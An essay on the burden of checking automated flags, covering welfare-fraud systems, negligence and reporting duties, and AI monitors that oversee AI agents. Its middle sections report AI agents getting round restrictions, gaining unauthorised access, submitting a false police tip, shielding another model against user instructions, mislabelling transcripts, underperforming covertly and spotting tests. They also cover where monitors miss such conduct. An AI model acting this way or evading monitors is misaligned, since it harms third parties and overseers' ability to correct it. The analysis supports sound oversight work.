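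In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests that companies sent over six months, nearly all to Google's web search. In about 4% of the requests, the material plainly didn't match the work the owner said it copied, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. About 28% raised other questions about their validity, such as whether the use was lawful. Users have a legal right to object to a removal, but Urban and colleagues found that they rarely do, so few of these mistakes are likely to be discovered.

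Complaints that people wrote themselves were no more accurate. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, about 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of the sample, but even without her requests, the share was more than a third. The effort of writing complaints had only kept down the number of bad ones.

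## False alarms and the duty to act on what is found

Companies sent so many copyright complaints that even a low error rate led to millions of mistaken ones. Inspecting everything likewise produces many errors when violations are rare, and it can leave an inspector with more suspicions than anyone has time to check.

### How a 1% error rate accuses 10,000 people

Suppose an agency holds a million files, one per person, and 100 of them contain a violation. Its software catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent files. It therefore flags 95 people correctly and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people wrongly, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

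If the agency inspected only a random sample of 1,000 files, the same software would raise about ten false flags. The flags would be no more reliable, and the sample would probably contain no violations, but one employee could check them in a day, at half an hour each. Checking 10,094 flags takes about 5,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly three people. An agency without that staff has to ignore most of the flags or act on them unchecked.

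| Inspection | Violations flagged | Innocent files flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 1,000, one check | 0.1 on average | 10 | 0.9% |
| All million, one check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All million, plus an independent second check | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| All million, plus a second check that repeats 80% of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 7,999 | 1.1% |

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 for half the flags from a single check to be right. Two ordinary checks can do nearly as well, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. If the software confuses people who share a name, a call to the person's employer will expose the error, while a second program reading the same records will probably repeat it.

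Even careful researchers can miss a shared error. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) describes a test of AI on financial paperwork in which one answer key wrongly put a client above certain legal size limits. Two models lost marks for the correct answer, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed the error, and Ahuja found it only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

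### Checking is now the expensive part

PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) notes that banks' fraud teams can investigate only a limited number of payments before the money leaves. Better detection doesn't add investigators, so a bank has to choose which alerts to investigate.

Ahuja tested four models on six kinds of document work to measure how much of an AI tool's output a person must review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. When the tool gave only answers, the reviewer had to check everything, because nothing indicated which answers were doubtful. When the tool also cited its sources and stated its confidence, the reviewer could start with the answers with the lowest stated confidence and stop after checking 49% of the output. Asking the tool to recheck its own work reduced that to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and did not detectably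 improve accuracy.

These savings are less certain than they look. The 1% limit held in 17 of 20 set-ups with citations and confidence and in 16 of 20 with the self-check, too small a difference to show which is more reliable. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. On summaries of real filings, the models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying their mistakes.

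An AI tool saves reviewers time when its answers are much quicker to check than to produce. A person needs only seconds to compare a fund's management fee with the line the tool cites. But deciding whether someone meant to deceive an unemployment office takes about as long when a tool has flagged the case as when it hasn't, because the reviewer still has to hear the person's account.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

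Michigan began accusing people of unemployment fraud by computer in October 2013. Its unemployment agency was deep in debt after the recession, and state auditors had found that it may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared what employers reported with what claimants had received. US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* sets out what followed a discrepancy:

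1. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
2. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. The system treated silence as intentional fraud. It treated some answers the same way, even if the claimant denied any intent to mislead.
3. MiDAS demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
4. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, the agency took tax refunds and then wages.

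The burden of proof therefore fell on the accused, and many learned of the accusation only after the deadline for appeal. Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency took his tax refund before reviewing his evidence. The agency later concluded that he had been entitled to every payment and returned the money.

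Some errors came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks and then lost their job, spreading the $6,000 over all 13 weeks made it look as if they had earned $462 a week while claiming benefits. This kind of averaging explained 72% of the reversals in one group of cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

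The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count. The fraud cases involved 49,910 people. The agency reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, or about 70% overall. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

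The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended fraud. MiDAS could not judge intent, even though intent was what justified the penalty.

The investigators may have helped, though the cases they saw may also have been different. The investigators were a poor second check because staff could decide cases with the same logic trees, or fixed chains of rules, that the computer used. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have examiners review the software's recommendations, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh.

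Appeals corrected few of the errors because people appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from this period. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and Michigan later banned the practice by law. The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the accused could seek damages. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 of them shared a further $20 million settlement in 2024. By then some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

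### Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare department had long compared benefit records with tax data, but officers reviewed only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files by hand each year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for payslips. From July 2015, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, a computer spread the income in a person's tax record evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

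Anyone who couldn't explain the difference owed the money. The later Royal Commission's report, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, describes how the work of gathering evidence moved from officers to recipients. People had to find old payslips to disprove a figure that the department hadn't confirmed with their employers.

Averaging earnings gives the right answer only for someone with a steady wage. According to ANU Reporter, the social-policy researcher Peter Whiteford found that earnings varied at least slightly for almost every recipient who had any. Repeating the calculation would not have helped, because the method itself was wrong.

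Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the number of people wrongly pursued at about 433,000. That is around 100,000 a year, five times the number of manual reviews previously done each year. The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from them and recovered about A$751 million before it stopped in November 2019.

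Debts that relied on averaging alone had no legal basis, but some of the people may have been overpaid, so this doesn't give an error rate comparable with Michigan's. HuffPost Australia published early figures from the responsible minister that show 7,456 debts cut to zero and another 12,524 reduced.

The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation and called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The New Daily (2026) reports that the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, more than it had ever claimed from recipients. In March 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission found that two people involved had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to the MP Andrew Wilkie (2026).

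Neither system used modern AI. MiDAS followed fixed rules, which the federal court called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt used simple division. The UK Home Office does use AI in processing asylum claims. *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the department faced a possible investigation in October 2026 after research by the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, questioned the safeguards. That dispute is about safeguards, not a count of false accusations, so it is weaker evidence of harm than the two older cases.

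Language models can read a payslip, so they can avoid crude errors like averaging. But when violations are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. In Ahuja's tests, the models screened names against a watchlist with 98.3% accuracy. The names included deliberate near-misses, so ordinary lists should be easier, but at that rate a million names would produce 17,000 mistakes, counting both false alarms and missed matches.

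### When a flag becomes knowledge

Automated inspection carries the risk of acting on a false alarm and of ignoring a correct one. Someone who could not read every file was seldom to blame for missing a warning in one of them. A firm has a weaker excuse if its software flagged the file.

The Robodebt litigation shows how much can depend on what an institution knew. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and he doubted that the claim for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care, would succeed. After new evidence emerged from the Royal Commission, the claimants added a claim of misfeasance in public office, alleging that officials had known the scheme was illegal or had been recklessly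 indifferent to whether it was. The 2026 settlement that followed was far larger than the first, although it also covered people the first had left out.

#### Negligence

Negligence law already takes the cost of inspection into account. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Reading the million files by hand, at $20 each, costs $20 million, or $200,000 for each of the 100 violations. Having software read each file for $0.02 and a person check each flagged file for $20 costs about $222,000, or $2,300 for each violation found. If a typical violation does $50,000 of harm, a firm that doesn't inspect its files may now be negligent, though it wasn't when the only option was to read them by hand.

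This calculation leaves out the 9,999 people the software wrongly flags. If each loses $100 worth of time and peace of mind, the cost rises to about $12,900 per violation found. Inspection is still worthwhile in this example, but it would not be if people lost their wages and tax refunds because of a false flag, as they did in Michigan.

An alert also leaves a record. Gilfix and Gicqueau, in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, argue that a bank's logged alerts and review decisions may affect lawsuits over payments that drained an elderly customer's account. The customer's lawyer can demand the log in discovery and ask why the bank released the money after its own software had flagged the payment.

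A firm doesn't necessarily know about every violation its software has flagged. If staff can check only 1,000 of the 10,094 flags, and choose them at random, about 86 true violations remain among the rest. Treating the firm as knowing about all 86 would penalise it for running the inspection. A fairer test of negligence is whether the firm had enough reviewers for the risk and chose sensibly which flags to read. US auditing rules go further and require auditors to investigate the items they flag when testing an account's details.

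#### Wilful blindness

A firm can't always escape responsibility by refusing to look. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. The law treats them much as if they knew. A manager who switches off an alert after it has repeatedly pointed to the same dishonest supplier may meet that standard, but a firm that never bought the software probably doesn't, because it has no specific suspicion to avoid confirming.

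### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 a shooter attacked the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account before the attack. British Columbia has sued the company in California, alleging that it flagged the shooter's conversations but failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

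Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that other plaintiffs allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly. OpenAI promised safety reforms after the attack, but British Columbia says the company never delivered them.

The ban makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the flag was one of many that nobody had considered. The ban also did little to protect others if the shooter could return. ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). The Canadian government said the revelations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

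In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients and knows each one. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. If software catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent users, reporting every flag would send the police after about 10,000 innocent people as well as the nine planning an attack.

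That is a good argument against a duty to report raw flags, but a weaker defence in this case. If the plaintiffs are right, someone at OpenAI had already judged the conversations serious enough to recommend calling the police. A duty that began only after such a human judgment would have covered Tumbler Ridge but not most of the 10,000 mistaken flags.

### Reporting too much, or not looking

Even a narrower duty can distort what firms do. A firm that wants only to minimise its costs will report a user when

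*p* × *L* > *r*,

where *p* is the chance that the user is dangerous, *L* is what the firm would pay for staying silent about a real danger, and *r* is the cost of making a report. If *L* is $1 million and a report costs $50, reporting pays whenever the chance exceeds one in 20,000. In the chatbot example, the chance that a flagged user is dangerous is about one in 1,100, so the firm saves money by sending every flag to the police. The police then have to do the checking, and the few reports that matter are harder to find among the rest.

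A firm could also avoid the duty by inspecting less, and US law on child sexual abuse material creates an incentive to do so. An online service must report such material if it becomes aware of it, but it doesn't have to search for it. This protects users from mandatory scanning of all their messages, but it also means a service that chooses to scan takes on reporting duties that a less careful competitor can avoid.

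Requiring every service to scan would remove that advantage, but the government would then be ordering companies to inspect everyone's messages, and it is unclear whether a machine reading them counts as a search. Protecting firms from liability for honest mistakes would make scanning less risky for them, but it would also weaken their incentive to check a flag before reporting it. Firms would check more carefully if they were liable for careless reports as well as for carelessly failing to report. However, a firm that faced both penalties would need more reviewers, and the cheapest way to avoid hiring them would still be to stop scanning.

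## AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Companies that run AI agents are short of reviewers too. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms, and a company's agents can easily take more steps in a day than its staff could read. Most rules for supervising AI assume that a person looks at what the system does, but developers increasingly give that work to a monitor, an AI system that reads another AI system's actions, outputs or reasoning and flags problems.

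### Rules that assume a human reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override a result and stop the system. This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

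Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system works. It doesn't require a person to read every output, so a company could argue that an AI monitor is enough if someone can still stop the system. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This rule guards against mistaken identity and would make sense even if checking took no effort. It also limits how many matches anyone can act on, because each one takes two people's time.

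In everyday use, supervision mostly takes two less formal forms. Many coding agents pause for the user's approval before a risky step, such as deleting a file. Companies also do spot checks, in which an engineer reads a few logs after the work is finished.

### More to review than people can read

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that oversight rules like Article 14 presume that reviewers can properly examine what they approve, and states the limit as an inequality. If *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewers' available time, people can review everything properly only if

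*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Suppose a company has five reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking agents' actions, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Together they can check 3,600 actions a day. If the agents take 36,000, the company can still say that people review its agents' work, but the reviewers can only check one in ten actions properly or give each one three seconds.

Evidence from other jobs suggests that rushed reviewers become lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were weaker. In hospitals, doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the drug-safety alerts from prescribing software, according to a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

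Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of its permission prompts. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, and an attentive user would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% concerned harmless steps. The patent research is better evidence of fatigue, since it shows what changed when examiners had less time.

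Many users stop approving individual steps. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is a reasonable way to supervise one agent but is hard to do with fifty.

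Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the work keeps growing. In Naito's model, if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. If the load doubles every year, the 95% cut postpones it by only 4.3 years. Naito has in mind institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how much outsiders submit. A company decides how many agents it runs, so it could slow them to a pace its reviewers can follow, but it would lose much of the benefit of having agents.

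### How a monitor works

Monitors differ in detail, but a typical one in deployment works roughly as follows:

1. Software records the agent's instructions and each action it takes. Some monitors also receive the agent's written reasoning.
2. A cheap filter looks for anything that might matter, such as a web address in a session that should have been offline.
3. A language model reads whatever the filter passes on and compares it with a written description of unwanted behaviour. It returns a category, a severity score and usually an explanation.
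4. If the score is above a threshold, the software blocks the action, alerts a person or does both. Otherwise the agent carries on.
5. The person reads the alert and the relevant part of the log, then decides whether to stop the agent, adjust the monitor or tell anyone outside the company.

Some monitors can block an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Other monitors read the log afterwards, so they don't slow the agent down, but they can't recall a message it has already sent.

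Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a check of the first kind. Its monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the result. A quick first stage sends anything doubtful to a second stage, which reasons before it decides. If the monitor refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user has to step in.

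Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 actions from real use. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of them, and the two stages together wrongly flagged only 0.4%. The full monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, but the sample is small and the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. The figures don't show how many of the 52 cases a tired user would have stopped, which is what anyone choosing between prompts and a monitor most needs to know.

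A low flag rate doesn't permanently solve the shortage of reviewers. A monitor that flags 0.4% of harmless actions produces 4,000 false alarms for every million of them. If the rate stays the same, the work of reviewing flags grows as fast as the agents' activity. The company then has to make the monitor more accurate, hire more reviewers, or raise the threshold for flagging, which causes the monitor to miss more harmful actions.

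### What laboratories have found in their own logs

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes using a version of GPT-5.4 to review the agents' reasoning and actions, usually within 30 minutes of the end of a session. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is at most about one alert per 20,000 sessions, few enough for people to read every alert.

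Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview are similarly low. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for the model, reports that monitoring of stored logs found it getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each appeared in fewer than 0.0002%. In ten million responses, that would mean fewer than 1,000 cases of getting round restrictions and fewer than 20 of each of the others. The rates include only what the monitor caught. Anthropic also had to clarify its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model, to say that its tests for weaknesses in the monitoring had covered one key component, not the full system.

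The most informative miss occurred during the search for logs, before any monitor had read them. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that an AI agent searched for the relevant logs and that the company scanned about 141,000 of them. The agent's search missed a set of logs from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while collecting logs to share with METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

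Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The value of a coverage figure like OpenAI's 99.9% depends on how complete the list of logs is, because a monitor will miss incidents in any logs it doesn't receive.

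### The false police tip

A month later Anthropic published a report on less serious cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that the company found them in a review of its models' activity that had begun in July. They fall into four groups:

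- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it didn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It called the practical effects minimal. The detailed examples came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic says most of these examples show "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction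 instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given.

One of the forms became public because the police said they had received it. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

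The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that only compared actions with those instructions could have allowed the tip. People who write instructions for a human assistant can leave out "don't invent a witness statement" because they expect the assistant to know not to. With an AI agent, someone may have to write that rule down or have the monitor look for harm as well as broken rules.

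The Philadelphia police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The spam label was lucky, since Anthropic's monitoring had not stopped the submission. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The time from submission to notification was actually 81 days, long enough for a detective to have spent weeks on the false lead.

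Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", and it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also thinks that some failures might not have happened if the test tasks had clearly stated their targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But real users give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and automated classifiers. Turning off the internet is the only one of these measures that works even if the monitor performs badly. However, it makes the tests less realistic for agents that normally work on the web, so Anthropic will presumably want to restore access.

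### Whether to rely on AI monitors

The case for AI monitors is largely that there is too much for people to review. If a person took five minutes to read each of the 481 million logs, the search would take about 20,000 working years. Even the 9.2 million that passed the first scan would take nearly 400. Without AI, Anthropic would have read a tiny sample of the logs or none. The fair comparison for a monitor is often no review at all, because nobody was going to approve every step attentively. A monitor can also stop an action within seconds, which a spot check the next morning can't do.

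Critics can point out that a monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. In the big search, Claude reviewed logs of Claude's own work. Two models with similar training may treat the same conduct as normal, and the monitor will then miss what the agent did wrong. A model from another company is a better check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

A monitor also may not always report what it finds. In case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, agents protected another model against the user's instructions or mislabelled a transcript, and labelling transcripts is a monitor's job. The researchers describe the cases as concrete examples that developers can measure and build safeguards against, so the cases don't show how often a deployed monitor would do this. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed a model's covert underperformance.

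Tests of either the agent or the monitor may be misleading, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains why it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail. The model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust that the model would behave the same way in real situations. Haiku 4.5 later sent the police tip, though good results on the blackmail tests would hardly have predicted an invented witness statement. Monitors have a related problem, because developers usually measure a monitor's recall on misbehaviour they have staged. If agents act differently when they suspect staging, the measured recall may not hold in normal use.

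Naito's main objection is about responsibility. A monitor that is sometimes wrong needs checking too, and a manager who approves work because an unchecked monitor passed it is certifying something that nobody reviewed. A good reply on accuracy is that people also make mistakes, and a company can measure a monitor's errors more easily than a tired employee's. Someone still has to answer for the result, however. A company could make one person responsible for the monitor's threshold, the logs it receives and the number of people who read its alerts. That person would need the power to change all three, because otherwise they would only be there to take the blame.

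Naito also rejects the argument that weak oversight is acceptable as long as AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. In high-stakes work, the total number of serious failures is what matters. If a monitor misses half as many violations per thousand actions as human reviewers did, but the agents take ten times as many actions, five times as many violations get through.

The evidence supports using AI monitors wherever the alternative is no review, but it doesn't support removing people from decisions that are hard to undo, such as paying an outside party, deleting the only copy of a file or sending a statement to the police. These decisions are probably a small share of an agent's work. If users had to approve only these, they would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully, although I know of no good trial that has tested this.

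### Checking the monitor

Once a monitor reads an agent's actions first, people sample the actions it cleared to see what it missed, rather than sampling the agent's actions to see how it behaves. If they sample 300 cleared actions and find none that the monitor should have flagged, the rule that auditors use puts the miss rate among all cleared actions below about 1%. Among ten million cleared actions, that still allows up to about 100,000 misses.

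Lowering the upper limit on the estimated violation rate to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each, so the company also needs other methods for rare and serious violations.

Human reviewers could sample more heavily from the actions that the monitor came close to flagging. Suppose the monitor cleared ten million actions, and 100,000 of them scored just below the threshold for flagging. If reviewers check 300 of those at random and find none that should have been flagged, the group probably contains fewer than 1,000 such misses. But this sample provides no information about the other 9.9 million actions, which the monitor rated as harmless, and the worst blind spots are likely to be there.

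Known incidents can also be used to test a search's recall, provided there are enough of them. Anthropic's large search found all four earlier incidents. If those four were a random sample of all serious incidents, this result would still be compatible with a recall as low as 47%, because a search with that recall would find all four about 5% of the time. They weren't a random sample, since earlier searches had already found them, so the lower limit may be below 47%.

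None of these methods finds logs that the monitor never received. To find them, a company needs another source, just as an auditor does to find unrecorded bills. It could compare the number of sessions in its computing records with the number in the monitor's list. Reports from outsiders, such as a website owner's complaint about a strange form, also help because they don't depend on the company's logs.

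### The people in the logs

Most of the logs in Anthropic's searches came from tests and training, where few real people appear. But a monitor that reads everything an agent did for a customer also reads what the customer asked for, which may include a medical question or a plan to leave a job. If the agent has access to an inbox, the log also contains messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. OpenAI's internal monitor reads employees' coding sessions, so the privacy problem is milder, but some employees might still object to a permanent record of their working day.

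A company can learn a good deal about how people use its models without having staff read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe one method in *Clio*, named after Anthropic's system for studying conversations with Claude. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
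3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, under instructions to leave out private details.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy for analysts to explore, and drops those that are too small.

The minimum group size protects individuals, because an analyst sees "help with job applications" only if enough people asked for it. It also makes the method unsuitable for finding rare violations, since a single invented police tip would never have formed a group. Grouping works well for detecting a scam run by thousands of users, but catching one dangerous session requires letting a machine read that session individually.

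Rules about access and storage have to protect people whose conversations an AI monitors. The monitor can score each conversation, keep the score, and discard the text unless the score is high. Staff can be allowed to see flagged text only for a recorded reason, and users could get a list of who looked, just as Norwegian taxpayers can see who has looked up their tax records. These explicit safeguards resemble the minimization rules that American intelligence agencies follow. They also have the same weakness, which is that whoever sets the threshold decides how many people lose their protection.

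How long a company keeps a conversation can already depend on whether its software flags it. Under consumer terms introduced in 2025, Anthropic normally deletes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If its software flags the conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. When violations are rare, most flags can be false alarms, so many of the people whose conversations are kept longest may have done nothing wrong. A company could reduce that harm by deleting the text as soon as a reviewer clears the flag.

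Deleting logs quickly can also destroy evidence of safety problems. In August, Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident, seven months after it happened. A 30-day limit would have erased the evidence. Those were test logs that involved no customers, so keeping them for years harms almost nobody. A company can sensibly keep such logs much longer than customers' conversations. If a business customer has arranged for the company to store nothing, a monitor has to catch problems as they happen, because nobody can search for them later.

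Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies that use those systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but European data-protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Courts can also order a company to keep data it promised to delete. In May 2025, in the copyright case over ChatGPT's use of news articles, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. Users had no say in this requirement, which lasted until late September.

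## Cheap inspection of officials and institutions

Scarce attention also protected officials and large institutions from public scrutiny. An agency could publish thousands of pages to justify a rule, and a police department could record every arrest on video, but hardly anyone had time to go through the material. AI can review these records as cheaply as it reads private messages.

### Why courts check procedure

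American courts review much of what federal agencies do, but they mostly check whether an agency kept a record, considered objections and gave reasons, and rarely decide whether it reached the right answer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces this habit to railway regulation. Congress created a commission in 1887 to regulate the railways, and judges couldn't redo its economic analysis. By 1913 the Supreme Court was asking only whether the commission had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure. Decades later, during deliberations over a technical air-pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that he would "go with the agency" when he got confused.

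Checking whether agencies followed procedure has become a lot of work, because they write long records in case somebody sues. A recent revision of the US limit on fine-particle pollution changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation.

Caputo argues that AI could let overseers test the substance of far more decisions. Congressional staff could ask a model which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how the result changes under different ones. An auditing system could recheck every decision on disability benefits instead of a sample. If human reviewers spent an hour on each decision, rechecking two million would take about 1,100 people working full time for a year. Caputo expects AI to help most with high-volume decisions like these, in which officials apply fairly definite criteria. When a rule trades one group's interests against another's,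 he wants AI to explain the choice but not make it.

Judges would still defer to agencies on some questions even if reading took no time or effort. Congress has assigned many choices to agencies, and a judge who could check every calculation would still have no authority to pick a different balance between clean air and cheap electricity. Caputo also accepts public participation as a separate reason to keep comment periods. Making reading easier mainly weakens the case for deferring on matters that a judge could check with enough time and expertise, such as whether a calculation is correct or a study supports the agency's claim.

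### Three proposals for agencies that use AI

Federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI of their own, and Caputo proposes three legal changes to govern them.

The first is a "Model and System Dossier" that would join the record courts review. It would describe what the system decides, what data trained it, how often it errs and for whom, how testers tried to break it, how it has changed and who is responsible for it. Someone wrongly refused benefits could then point to an error rate that the agency had measured and ignored. Caputo raises the objection that a dossier adds paperwork to a government that already has too much. He replies that one evaluation can support many decisions, so oversight should grow more slowly than the work it covers. He concedes that the proposal fails if audit costs instead rise in step with the complexity of the models. Suppliers may also withhold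 details as trade secrets. Caputo would let courts order confidential disclosure, and he would bar systems that nobody can evaluate from decisions about people's rights.

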